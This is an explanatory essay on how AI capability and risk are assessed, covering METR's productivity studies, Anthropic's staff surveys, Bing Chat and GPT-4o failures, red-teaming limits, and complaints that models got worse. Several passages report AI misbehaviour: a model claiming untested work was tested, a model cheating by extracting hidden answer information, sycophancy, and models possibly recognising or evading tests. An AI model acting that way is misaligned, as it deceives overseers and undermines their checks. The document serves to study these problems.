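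The study had other problems. Some developers didn't finish all the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others did something else while an AI agent worked on a task, and then found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed with and without AI, which comparing times doesn't measure.

METR thinks developers probably gained more speed from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It bases this view partly on conversations with participants, a kind of self-report that its first trial had called into question. Even for the ten returning developers, the later trial couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of more practice in using them.

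### What 349 technical workers reported

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast. METR also used three questions about how much AI changed the value of their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times.

Speed and value can differ because people take on different work once AI makes it cheap. METR gives the example of someone who spends a tenth of the week on a small website that would have taken 30 times as long without AI. If AI makes no difference to the rest of the week, this person's average speed is

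0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times

what it was before. But the website may be worth very little, and without AI the person would probably never have built it. METR suspects that staff at Anthropic think of speed in this way when they answer questions about productivity, and so overstate how much AI adds.

Asking about value doesn't guarantee an accurate answer either. METR designed two of its three questions to have roughly reciprocal answers. For example, someone who would have needed two months without AI to produce work as valuable as last month's should also say that they would have produced about half as much value last month without AI. The answers were meaningfully inconsistent. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

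People who used AI more, or had used it for longer, reported larger gains. As in Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced Claude users, either skill or self-selection could explain this. Habit could also play a part, because people who rarely work without AI may struggle to remember how fast they worked without it. One developer in the second trial compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The survey didn't measure respondents' actual gains, so it can't show which explanation is right.

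METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR offers four possible explanations:

- They knew about the first trial and corrected their estimates towards the truth.
- They knew about it and corrected too far.
- Their work contains different tasks.
- They have less freedom to switch to tasks on which AI gives a large gain.

METR weakly favours the first explanation. If either of the first two is right, part of a self-report reflects what the person has read about other people's mistakes, which would make it hard to compare groups with different reading habits. A small trial with METR's own staff could test all four explanations by measuring how much the staff really gain.

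Respondents also estimated their gains in other years, with a median of 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027. METR notes that the March 2025 figure fits what developers in its early trial believed about their speed at the time. Those developers were wrong, and although the survey respondents' gains may have been real, since they were different people doing different tasks, agreement between the two sets of self-reports is weak confirmation because both could contain the same error.

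Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more willing to take a long survey. METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies. It recommends asking managers or productivity researchers about value, since they might give more grounded answers than individual staff.

### The question Anthropic put to 16 staff

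At Anthropic, a much smaller survey became the main evidence in a judgment about catastrophic risk. The company's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, considered whether Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, could automate research and development. Automated research could speed up technology enough to upset the balance of power between nations. Automated AI research could also make models more capable faster than anyone could make them safe.

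One of Anthropic's capability thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. As evidence that earlier models fell short, Anthropic could point to research tasks they failed. But it reported that Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of these research tasks in the model's system card, a document describing the tests a company has run on a model. On one set of tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out the model having reached the threshold, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Anthropic therefore based its judgment mainly on a survey of its technical staff.

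The survey asked 16 people whether Opus 4.6 had a more than 50% chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tooling and scaffolding (the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions). At first, 11 said a replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic contacted the last five. Several had given inconsistent answers, such as doubting that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or reporting that it hardly improved their own productivity. Anthropic says all five either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final count as 0 of 16.

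Staff also said the model struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work, weigh the organisation's priorities and revise a plan when it learned something new. They estimated that it raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%. The descriptions of its weaknesses are probably better evidence than the count, because others can check them against the model's work. Anthropic did some of this checking and found a significant number of real research tasks that Opus 4.6 had failed and that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward.

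The Risk Report concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. The system card had been more guarded about the threshold itself, calling the case for ruling it out "more tenuous than for any previous model" and predicting that near-future models could well cross it.

### METR's objections to the survey

In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

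The lowest probability that staff could choose was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The published result would have been the same whether all 16 had put the chance that the model could soon replace an entry-level colleague at 45% or at 1%. A conclusion of very low risk needs estimates much closer to 1%. METR suggested adding an answer such as "less than 1%" or letting people enter any percentage.

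METR also thought the survey's framing might have encouraged low estimates. The title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's label for stricter safeguards, and the opening lines told staff that their answers would help the company decide whether the model required it. The crucial question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor issue and did not object to telling staff what the survey was for. Anthropic could have measured the effect by giving half the staff a neutral version, but with eight people in each group it could have detected only a very large difference.

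Anthropic had good reason to follow up with staff whose survey answers seemed contradictory, but it contacted only those whose answers implied a higher risk. Suppose that 20 of 100 staff believe the model meets the threshold and 80 don't, and that 15% of each group misread the question and give the opposite answer. Then 17 believers and 12 non-believers say yes. If the company asks only these 29 to clarify, it removes the 12 mistaken answers but misses the three believers who said no by mistake. The corrected count of 17 is closer to the true figure of 20 than the original 29 was, but the remaining error makes the model look less capable, which is the more dangerous direction for a survey meant to rule a capability out.

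METR raised a different concern, that staff might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form. It had no particular reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

One of the five never directly answered the question after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question, and the Risk Report said that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold. In its original review, METR objected that this counted a missing response as a negative one. It would have been more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50%, some after a follow-up, and that the sixteenth person's view was unclear. METR dropped the objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

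With only 16 responses, the result could also depend on who happened to take part. If the respondents had been a random sample of the technical staff, a count of zero would be compatible with up to about 21% of the staff believing that the model met the threshold. METR treated sample size as a minor issue, which seems right, because asking more people gives a better estimate of what the staff believe but doesn't correct a mistake that most of them share.

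METR still doubted whether staff can judge a model's upper limits at all. It cited its developer trial and was especially sceptical of estimates from people who had spent little time with the model. However, the trial doesn't show which way Anthropic's staff would err. Its developers overestimated how much AI helped them. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 would be even further from replacing a researcher than they thought. But people with little practice may also underestimate what the model could do with better elicitation.

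One of Anthropic's own tests shows how large this second error could be. Opus 4.6 made low-level code run 190 times faster with Anthropic's standard scaffold and 427 times faster with an experimental one. Anthropic estimated that a human expert would need about 40 hours to make it 300 times faster. Someone who had used the model only with the standard scaffold would have seen less than half of the speed-up it could achieve.

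Anthropic deliberately included staff from infrastructure and general research roles, because the model's heaviest users might do work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged that people without much experience of a model can't have an informed opinion of it. Anthropic could reduce this conflict by asking ordinary staff how much of their work the model does now, and asking its most skilled users to estimate how much more the model could do with better tools. METR asked Anthropic to state what access respondents had and for how long. The Risk Report says only that some had used versions of the model from before the final one.

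### Why METR still agreed with the conclusion

Despite these objections, METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. It said it would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the original Risk Report. But METR had run its own tests, and the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and details of how staff used it, which METR found helpful but not enough on their own.

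Much of this evidence did not exist when Anthropic released the model. Months of public use can show that a release was safe, but the survey was meant to help Anthropic decide beforehand. METR's agreement is therefore little evidence that a similar survey would identify a model that had crossed the threshold. When the model came out, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Claude Opus 4.6*, published on thezvi. He thought Anthropic had been right to release it under its existing safeguards, but that the process was breaking down and might not produce the right answer for Opus 5.

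METR had two further objections that a better survey would not resolve. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed that models would automate AI research before dangerous work in fields such as biology. METR found this plausible but wanted an argument for it. METR also pointed out that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could replace researchers. If models did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, progress might become dangerously fast even if every respondent truthfully said that the model could not replace a colleague.

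The review was not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto its publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR says it wants to limit such powers in future to redacting sensitive information.

### Staff impressions of later models

Anthropic surveyed its staff again for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model, one of 18 respondents thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as they had for Opus 4.6, but it didn't have those discussions this time.

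The first answers hardly changed between the two models, at 5 of 16 for Opus 4.6 and 5 of 18 for Mythos Preview, although the published figures rose from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18. Yet Mythos Preview was much more capable. In an external test based on unpublished machine learning research, it rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two. Staff might have raised their standards as the models improved, or understood the threshold better the second time. Chance could also have hidden a real increase, since there were few respondents and Anthropic does not report whether they were the same people each time.

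Anthropic gave the survey less weight than before. It said the most important evidence was its extensive daily use of the model, which did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, the person in charge of its safety policy, made this judgment after talking to employees and watching how research was going. Anthropic admitted that the basis for such a judgment is hard to show to outsiders. The officer could draw on many more people and tasks than 18 questionnaires could cover, but an outsider can criticise a questionnaire, as METR had done, more easily than an overall impression.

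In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview internally, Anthropic staff claimed several times that the model had independently produced a major research contribution. Anthropic investigated and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than staff had thought or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In other cases, once Anthropic had worked out the full timeline, it was less clear who deserved the credit.

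Anthropic notes that it followed up only positive claims, so these could have shrunk on closer inspection even if people don't overrate a new model on average. Suppose that every contribution is worth 10 points and that first judgments are 5 points too high half the time and 5 points too low the other half. People announce the contributions that look like 15, and closer inspection lowers each of them to 10. Nobody goes back to those that looked like 5. First impressions are then right on average, but every claim the company checks is exaggerated. Anthropic could have found out whether its staff were biased by also checking a sample of cases in which they thought the model had contributed little.

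The system card includes an example of how an impression can change within one session. A user asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on computer chips, and it produced a long document with interactive figures. Over 38 turns, the user found four factual errors. The user asked for fact-checking twice and still found mistakes afterwards. Someone who had stopped after the first draft might have been very impressed.

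### From productivity to the pace of research

Anthropic also used staff estimates in its argument about how fast AI was improving AI. Technical staff said that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (a geometric mean, apparently from the 130-person Slack poll that METR mentions). Anthropic's new threshold would be crossed if the pace of AI progress doubled, but it argued that fourfold productivity would not double the pace, because research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale. It estimated that doubling the pace would require productivity to rise about ten times as much as staff had reported.

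A simple formula shows what this implies. Assume that

progress multiplier = (productivity multiplier)^e,

where e measures how strongly progress depends on researchers' output. If it takes 40 times the productivity to double progress, then e is about 0.19, and fourfold productivity makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If staff had overestimated and their true gain was only twofold, the figure would be about 1.14. An error in the self-reports therefore makes little difference to the conclusion. An error in e could matter much more, since with e at 0.5 a fourfold gain would be just enough to double the pace. Anthropic doesn't publish the estimates behind its figure in the card, and the formula is only an approximation of its reasoning.

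There was also a sign that progress had accelerated. Anthropic combined many benchmark results into one score for each of its models and found that the scores had recently risen between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it split the period. It attributed this to advances by human researchers, and said that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm that AI had given them no significant help. These interviews were also self-reports, and researchers may find it hard to say how much of an idea they owe to a tool they use all day, and may prefer not to give it much credit. But the models available at the time were older and weaker, which makes it more plausible that the ideas were the researchers' own.

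In June, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, again judged the model well below the level of the company's engineers in AI research. Anthropic supported this with examples of the model's failures and of its internal use, the trend in benchmark scores, measures of how much AI had accelerated research, and external tests. METR's tests were consistent with the conclusion. In one of the failures, Claude said it had tested a piece of work from end to end when it had not. A user who believed this would have counted a failure as a success, so such errors can inflate staff impressions of the model as well as provide evidence against them. The failure examples are concrete enough for an outsider to understand, but Anthropic chose them to illustrate weaknesses, so they don't show how often the model fails. Anthropic reached much the same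 conclusion about Claude Fable 5.1, and METR's tests again supported it.

In August, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low in its second Risk Report, but with noticeably less conviction than before, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The February rating was "very low", but that report also used "low" in places, so the change of wording may not mean much. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company said that AI had made its internal research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast. Claude was by then writing a large majority of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems.

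No single researcher can see the pace of a whole laboratory, so asking more staff whether a model could replace a colleague would not show how close Anthropic is to that threshold. Benchmark trends can show that progress has sped up, but not how much of the speedup came from AI. Working that out requires an estimate of how fast the research would have gone without AI, and the developers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped up their own work when it had slowed it down.

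## Bing Chat and GPT-4o: what short testing missed before release

Companies also rely on red-teamers and other testers, who often see a model only briefly before its release and can miss serious faults. Microsoft tested Bing Chat for months but learned that it behaved oddly in long conversations only after the public began trying it in February 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the updated model flattered people and agreed with them too much.

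### Bing Chat in long conversations

Bing Chat combined Microsoft's search engine with OpenAI's GPT-4. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the two companies began red-teaming the model in the late summer of 2022. A team of experts then ran many rounds of red-teaming on Bing Chat itself, and other testers looked for weaknesses without trying to attack it.

After a week of public testing, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that Bing could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into unhelpful answers or an unintended tone. Microsoft explained that long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the user's tone. Both explanations fit the product's design, because Bing sent the model the recent conversation with each new message, along with search results and Microsoft's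 standing instructions. An odd answer could therefore influence the next one, and a hostile exchange could escalate.

Months of testing won't reveal problems that appear only in long conversations if every test conversation is short. Microsoft may have run few long tests because it was testing a search tool. It said it had not fully foreseen that people would use the chat for entertainment, and a few early sessions lasted two hours. User ratings also gave little warning, since 71% of users gave the AI's answers a thumbs up, and a rating of one answer doesn't measure what happens 20 answers later.

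Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. In a later post, it said that the vast majority of people found what they wanted within five turns, and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users asked for longer chats, so Microsoft soon raised the limits to six and 60. By September 2023 the limit per session was 30 turns, and Search Engine Roundtable quoted the Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin as saying that nobody reached it.

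The first limit stopped users from having the long conversations in which the model had failed, without making the model any better at them. Such a limit is reasonable for a search engine but would make little sense for a coding agent that has to work for hours.

Some users had complained before the launch, so a lack of long tests may not fully explain why Microsoft missed the problem. Parakhin at first said that "Sydney", Microsoft's code name for the chatbot, had run in several markets for a year without similar complaints. But Semafor found posts on Microsoft's support forum from a test in India. The chatbot had told one user that she was "irrelevant and doomed", and another wanted Microsoft to fix or remove it. The customer service representative who answered didn't seem to know which product they meant. Parakhin later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases.

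Fortune (2023) dates one complaint to 23 November 2022, more than two months before the launch, but could not confirm that the chatbot's replies were authentic. The Indian tests also began with earlier models, so the cause may have been different. Even so, more testing would not have helped if the results never reached the people deciding on the release.

### What 300 clean trials can rule out

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, and testers hold n independent conversations with it. The chance that they see no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

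(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 conversations without a failure, the upper bound is 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a million conversations would produce 10,000 failures. The true number could be much lower, even zero, but 300 clean trials aren't enough to establish that. Testers would need about 3 million clean trials to lower the bound to one failure in a million.

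The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers use 30 prompts ten times each, and the model answers each prompt much the same way each time, they have effectively run about 30 trials, and the upper bound is close to 10%.

The trials must also resemble real use. Suppose that 1% of conversations are long, that a tenth of the long ones go wrong, and that short ones never do. The overall failure rate is 0.1%, or 1,000 failures in a million conversations. Testers who hold 300 conversations of typical lengths have a 74% chance of seeing no failures (0.999³⁰⁰), and testers who hold only short conversations will never see any. Testers who hold 30 long conversations have a 96% chance of seeing at least one failure.

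Red-teamers choose the conversations they most expect to go wrong. If they choose well, 300 attempts without a failure are more reassuring than 300 ordinary chats without one, but they don't give a failure rate for ordinary users. They may also be weak evidence about attacks the red-teamers didn't think of. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and if each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

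A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that neither Claude Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research in its tests. It did not conclude that they never would, because it had tried a limited number of scenarios and the models might have known they were being tested. More trials of the same kind would lower the statistical upper bound on the rate of sabotage, but they would not resolve either limitation.

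### Why GPT-4o's good ratings misled OpenAI

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company's testers found odd about the GPT-4o update before its release, and why OpenAI released it anyway. Sycophancy here means trying to please the user. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated test results generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small share of users the new version and comparing their reactions with those of other users. Those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered direct harm by malicious users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time.

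OpenAI also has experienced staff talk to each new model, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of them said that the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. Despite these impressions, OpenAI released the update, which had good scores, because the users who had tried it liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

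The release took two days and finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test also used these ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model that has learned to win approval will do well on a test of approval whether or not it has become more useful, so testing it on more users would only have measured its popularity more precisely.

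People also give their ratings before they know how the advice turned out. Someone who asks a chatbot about quitting a job may like being told that the plan is brave, then regret quitting three months later. Suppose an agreeable model adds 5 points to a user's satisfaction in every conversation, but one conversation in 100 leads to a bad decision that eventually lowers the user's satisfaction by 1,000 points. The average effect is 5 − 10 = −5 points per conversation, but a one-week test that ends before the regrets begin will record +5.

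OpenAI said in its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That should help with advice people come to regret, but someone can stay satisfied for years with a model that always agrees with them.

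GPT-4o's sycophancy was clear within two days of the full release, and some of OpenAI's staff had sensed a problem before that. OpenAI might therefore not have needed a longer A/B test if it had measured sycophancy directly or given more weight to its testers' doubts. Bing's problem, however, was visible to testers only if they continued a conversation for long enough.

It is easy to say afterwards that OpenAI should have listened to its testers. How much weight their doubts deserved depends on how often they have similar doubts about good updates. Suppose that 5% of updates have a serious fault, and that some testers feel uneasy about 80% of those and 30% of the rest. When testers feel uneasy, the chance of a serious fault is

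(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 12%.

A 12% chance may not justify cancelling an update, but it would justify a few more days of testing. The figures are invented, but OpenAI could get real ones by recording its testers' doubts about every update and checking what happened after release.

OpenAI said it would block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give hands-on testing more weight, and announce even subtle updates. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release. They could find problems that staff miss, but people who sign up to try a new model early may also be unusually inclined to like it.

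### What is known about red-teamers' experience

Practice probably makes red-teamers better at finding faults, but there seems to be little direct evidence of how much. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test in which researchers invited 405 people to attack a defence against misuse. Applicants rated their own experience, from beginners to full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by finding security flaws. Most of those invited had tried to get around a model's safeguards before. Their experience levels alone don't show whether the veterans found more faults than the beginners.

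*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compared expert-designed attacks with random combinations of the same components. The experts' attacks succeeded more often on every model. On the two most vulnerable models, they worked best in much the same subject areas as the random ones, so expertise seems to have helped people exploit known weaknesses more than discover new kinds. But the comparison did not include attacks designed by less experienced people.

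Results from different groups of testers are also hard to compare because red-teaming has no standard measure of success, as *Effective Automation to Support the Human Infrastructure in AI Red Teaming* (2025) points out. Testers' instructions may matter too. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) had AI models make 22,500 attacks on other models under 45 sets of instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples of harm, and less often when they included explicit definitions of harm. The experiment used no human attackers, but if people react to instructions in a similar way, two equally experienced teams given different instructions could reach different verdicts on the same model.

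Human red-teaming sessions can be very short. Feffer and colleagues also reviewed 228 earlier works on red-teaming, 38 of them about manual exercises, and found time limits from 30 minutes to two weeks. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people tried to get harmful answers from a model in 45-minute sessions. They made 82 attempts, of which 52 succeeded, 14 were ambiguous and 16 failed. At that pace, one person would need about 55 hours to make 300 attempts. The attempts averaged 6.7 turns and the longest took 26, so some testers persist long enough to see a problem like Bing's. But a single session is too short to show whether people improve with practice or tire of the work.

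Testers might also become habituated to bad answers. An answer that shocks someone on the first day might look normal after a month, and the person might stop reporting it. Researchers have hardly studied whether this happens. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) found little empirical research of any kind on the psychological effects of red-teaming. According to *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), red-teamers have reported guilt, nightmares, intrusive thoughts and hypervigilance. These symptoms don't show whether testers become more or less likely to notice a fault, though hypervigilance might make them quicker to see one.

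Habituation would weaken the evidence from a test in which no failures are reported. If testers notice only half of a model's failures, 300 trials without a reported failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 2% instead of 1%, or up to 20,000 failures in a million conversations. Researchers could measure the effect by having testers rate the same transcripts in their first and last weeks, mixed with new ones so the repeats are harder to recognise.

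### How long outside testers get

Outside testers have often had only a week or two with a new model. miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the published figures with the help of an AI model and checked some of them by hand. They include:

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Testing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
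| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many companies don't publish these times, so the published ones may not be typical. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. None of the evaluations in the table lasted that long, although METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release.

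Some testers have said they needed more time. Apollo Research, which also received early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, got the first one 12 days before the release. It declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Declining was more informative than reporting no problems after a few hurried tests would have been, since readers could easily have taken such a report as approval.

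A week of testing can reveal a problem like Bing's if someone thinks to hold long conversations, but it is too short to learn whether people will regret a model's advice three months later. Companies also keep changing their models after the testers have finished. Red-teamers had access to versions of the original GPT-4o for about two and a half months before its release in May 2024, but OpenAI made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness over the following year. OpenAI reserves red-teaming for frontier models and risky new product features, and doesn't mention red-teaming the sycophantic update.

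More testing time would not solve every problem. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate how long a person would take to do the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol could complete with 50% success. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden information about the answers. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR did not consider either figure a robust measurement.

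METR found the visible misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection. It thought ordinary testing before release could not settle whether a model had learned this, however long the testing lasted, because testers would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

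METR's work on Claude Mythos 5.2 shows how access can affect what evaluators are able to assess. METR (2026) based its pre-release observations on an early version of the model and some information from Anthropic. It referred readers to a later assessment, based on much more internal information, for a broader view of how far Anthropic had automated AI research.

Access for outside testers has not grown steadily. In September 2026, Kelly reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026) that Anthropic had, for the first time, left UK AISI out of pre-release testing of one of its models. The same month, OpenAI said it would let outside groups test models during training, but Constantin noted in *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (2026) that the company had named no partners and set no terms of access.

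OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside researchers "employee level" access. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than Altman had promised. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the programme fell short. Assessors who worked inside a company for months could see how a model behaves in long use and what happens after its mistakes, but they might also get used to its faults, as the company's own staff might.

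## Complaints that a model has got worse

People keep judging a model after its release, and many come to believe that it is getting worse. Their estimate J(t) has fallen, and they assume that the model's performance C(t) has fallen too. They may be right, but a model can seem to decline for at least five reasons:

- The company has changed the model or the way it serves the model to users, such as the hardware, the settings or the software around it.
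- Users now bring it harder tasks.
- Users' standards have risen.
- The novelty has faded.
- Some users had a run of bad results, noticed it and told others.

Bad luck alone can produce a lot of complaints. Suppose a model gets 75% of tasks right and a million people each give it 20 tasks a week. In any week, about 14,000 of them will see it fail at least half of their tasks, although the model hasn't changed. About 24,000 will see it get at least 19 tasks right, but they have less reason to post about it.

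Changes in how a model is served can be hard for users to see. Anthropic at first hid some safeguards that limited Claude Fable 5's help with developing frontier language models. According to Fortune (2026), the company later decided to make them visible and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". According to *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic added a safety filter at the end of June that flags more harmless coding requests than before and passes them to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Users get a notice, but anyone who missed it might think Fable 5 had become worse at programming.

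### The 2023 dispute over GPT-4

By July 2023, many ChatGPT users had been convinced for a couple of months that GPT-4 was getting worse. Some suspected OpenAI of cutting costs, which OpenAI denied. The programmer and blogger Willison (2023) thought it more likely that people were noticing more flaws now that the novelty had worn off. But he also criticised OpenAI for not documenting its changes.

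Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two versions of GPT-4 that OpenAI had kept available, one from March and one from June. One test used 50 easy problems from LeetCode, a website that checks programming solutions automatically. The prompt asked for code only. The June version usually added triple quotes before and after its code, which made the website reject it. Chen and colleagues also scored the answers after removing this extra text:

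| Share of answers that passed | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, exactly as returned | 52% | 10% |
| GPT-4, extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, exactly as returned | 22% | 2% |
| GPT-3.5, extra text removed | 46% | 48% |

GPT-4's answers therefore show either a collapse or an improvement, depending on which score is used. The first score matters to someone whose program runs the answers automatically, and the second to someone who copies the code out of a chat window. With only 50 problems, the rise from 52% to 70% is slightly less than twice its standard error, so it is weak evidence that GPT-4 had become better at programming, but there is no sign that it had become worse.

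Format can also make a model seem to improve. In another test, GPT-4 answered questions through a program that accepted only replies in a fixed format. Its score rose from 1.2% in March to 37.8%, but at least some of the March failures were correct answers that the program couldn't read.

The first version of the study did not check whether the code was correct. In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2023), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor found no evidence in that version that GPT-4 had lost any capability. They explained that a model gets its capabilities from a long and expensive first stage of training. Companies then adjust its behaviour with cheaper fine-tuning, which can bring out or suppress a capability. A prompt that worked in March may therefore fail in June even if another prompt would still get the right answer.

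They also objected to a test of whether GPT-4 could recognise prime numbers, because all 500 numbers in it were prime. When they added 500 composite numbers, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite", so both were mostly guessing. In Chen and colleagues' revised paper, which also includes composites, accuracy still fell from 84% to 51%.

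The choice of composites probably explains much of the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew at random from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have such a factor. A model that checks a few small factors and otherwise guesses "prime" would do well on Chen and colleagues' numbers and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's. The March version usually wrote out some working, and its answers averaged 638 characters, while the June version's averaged four, although the prompt asked it to think step by step. People who used this prompt did get worse answers in June, even if the model could still have done better with a different one. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this possibility is little comfort to users whose usual methods no longer work.

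Even a small overall decline can look large to someone who remembers what used to work. On questions from a US medical exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed. Up to about 8% of its answers may have gone from right to wrong, and 4% from wrong to right. A user who noticed only the new mistakes could then think the decline was twice as large as it was. In Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, Zou said it was very hard to tell in general whether GPT-4 was getting better or worse.

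### The faults behind complaints in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the problems to three faults in the systems that run the model.

The first, on 5 August, sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August made this far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two faults arrived on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the model choose the wrong next word, and the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

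About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. A rare fault can reach many people because each person sends many requests. If a fault affects 0.8% of requests, someone who sends 45 independent requests has a 30% chance of encountering it at least once. These requests were not independent, because follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. Some people got many bad answers while others saw nothing unusual, which made their reports seem contradictory.

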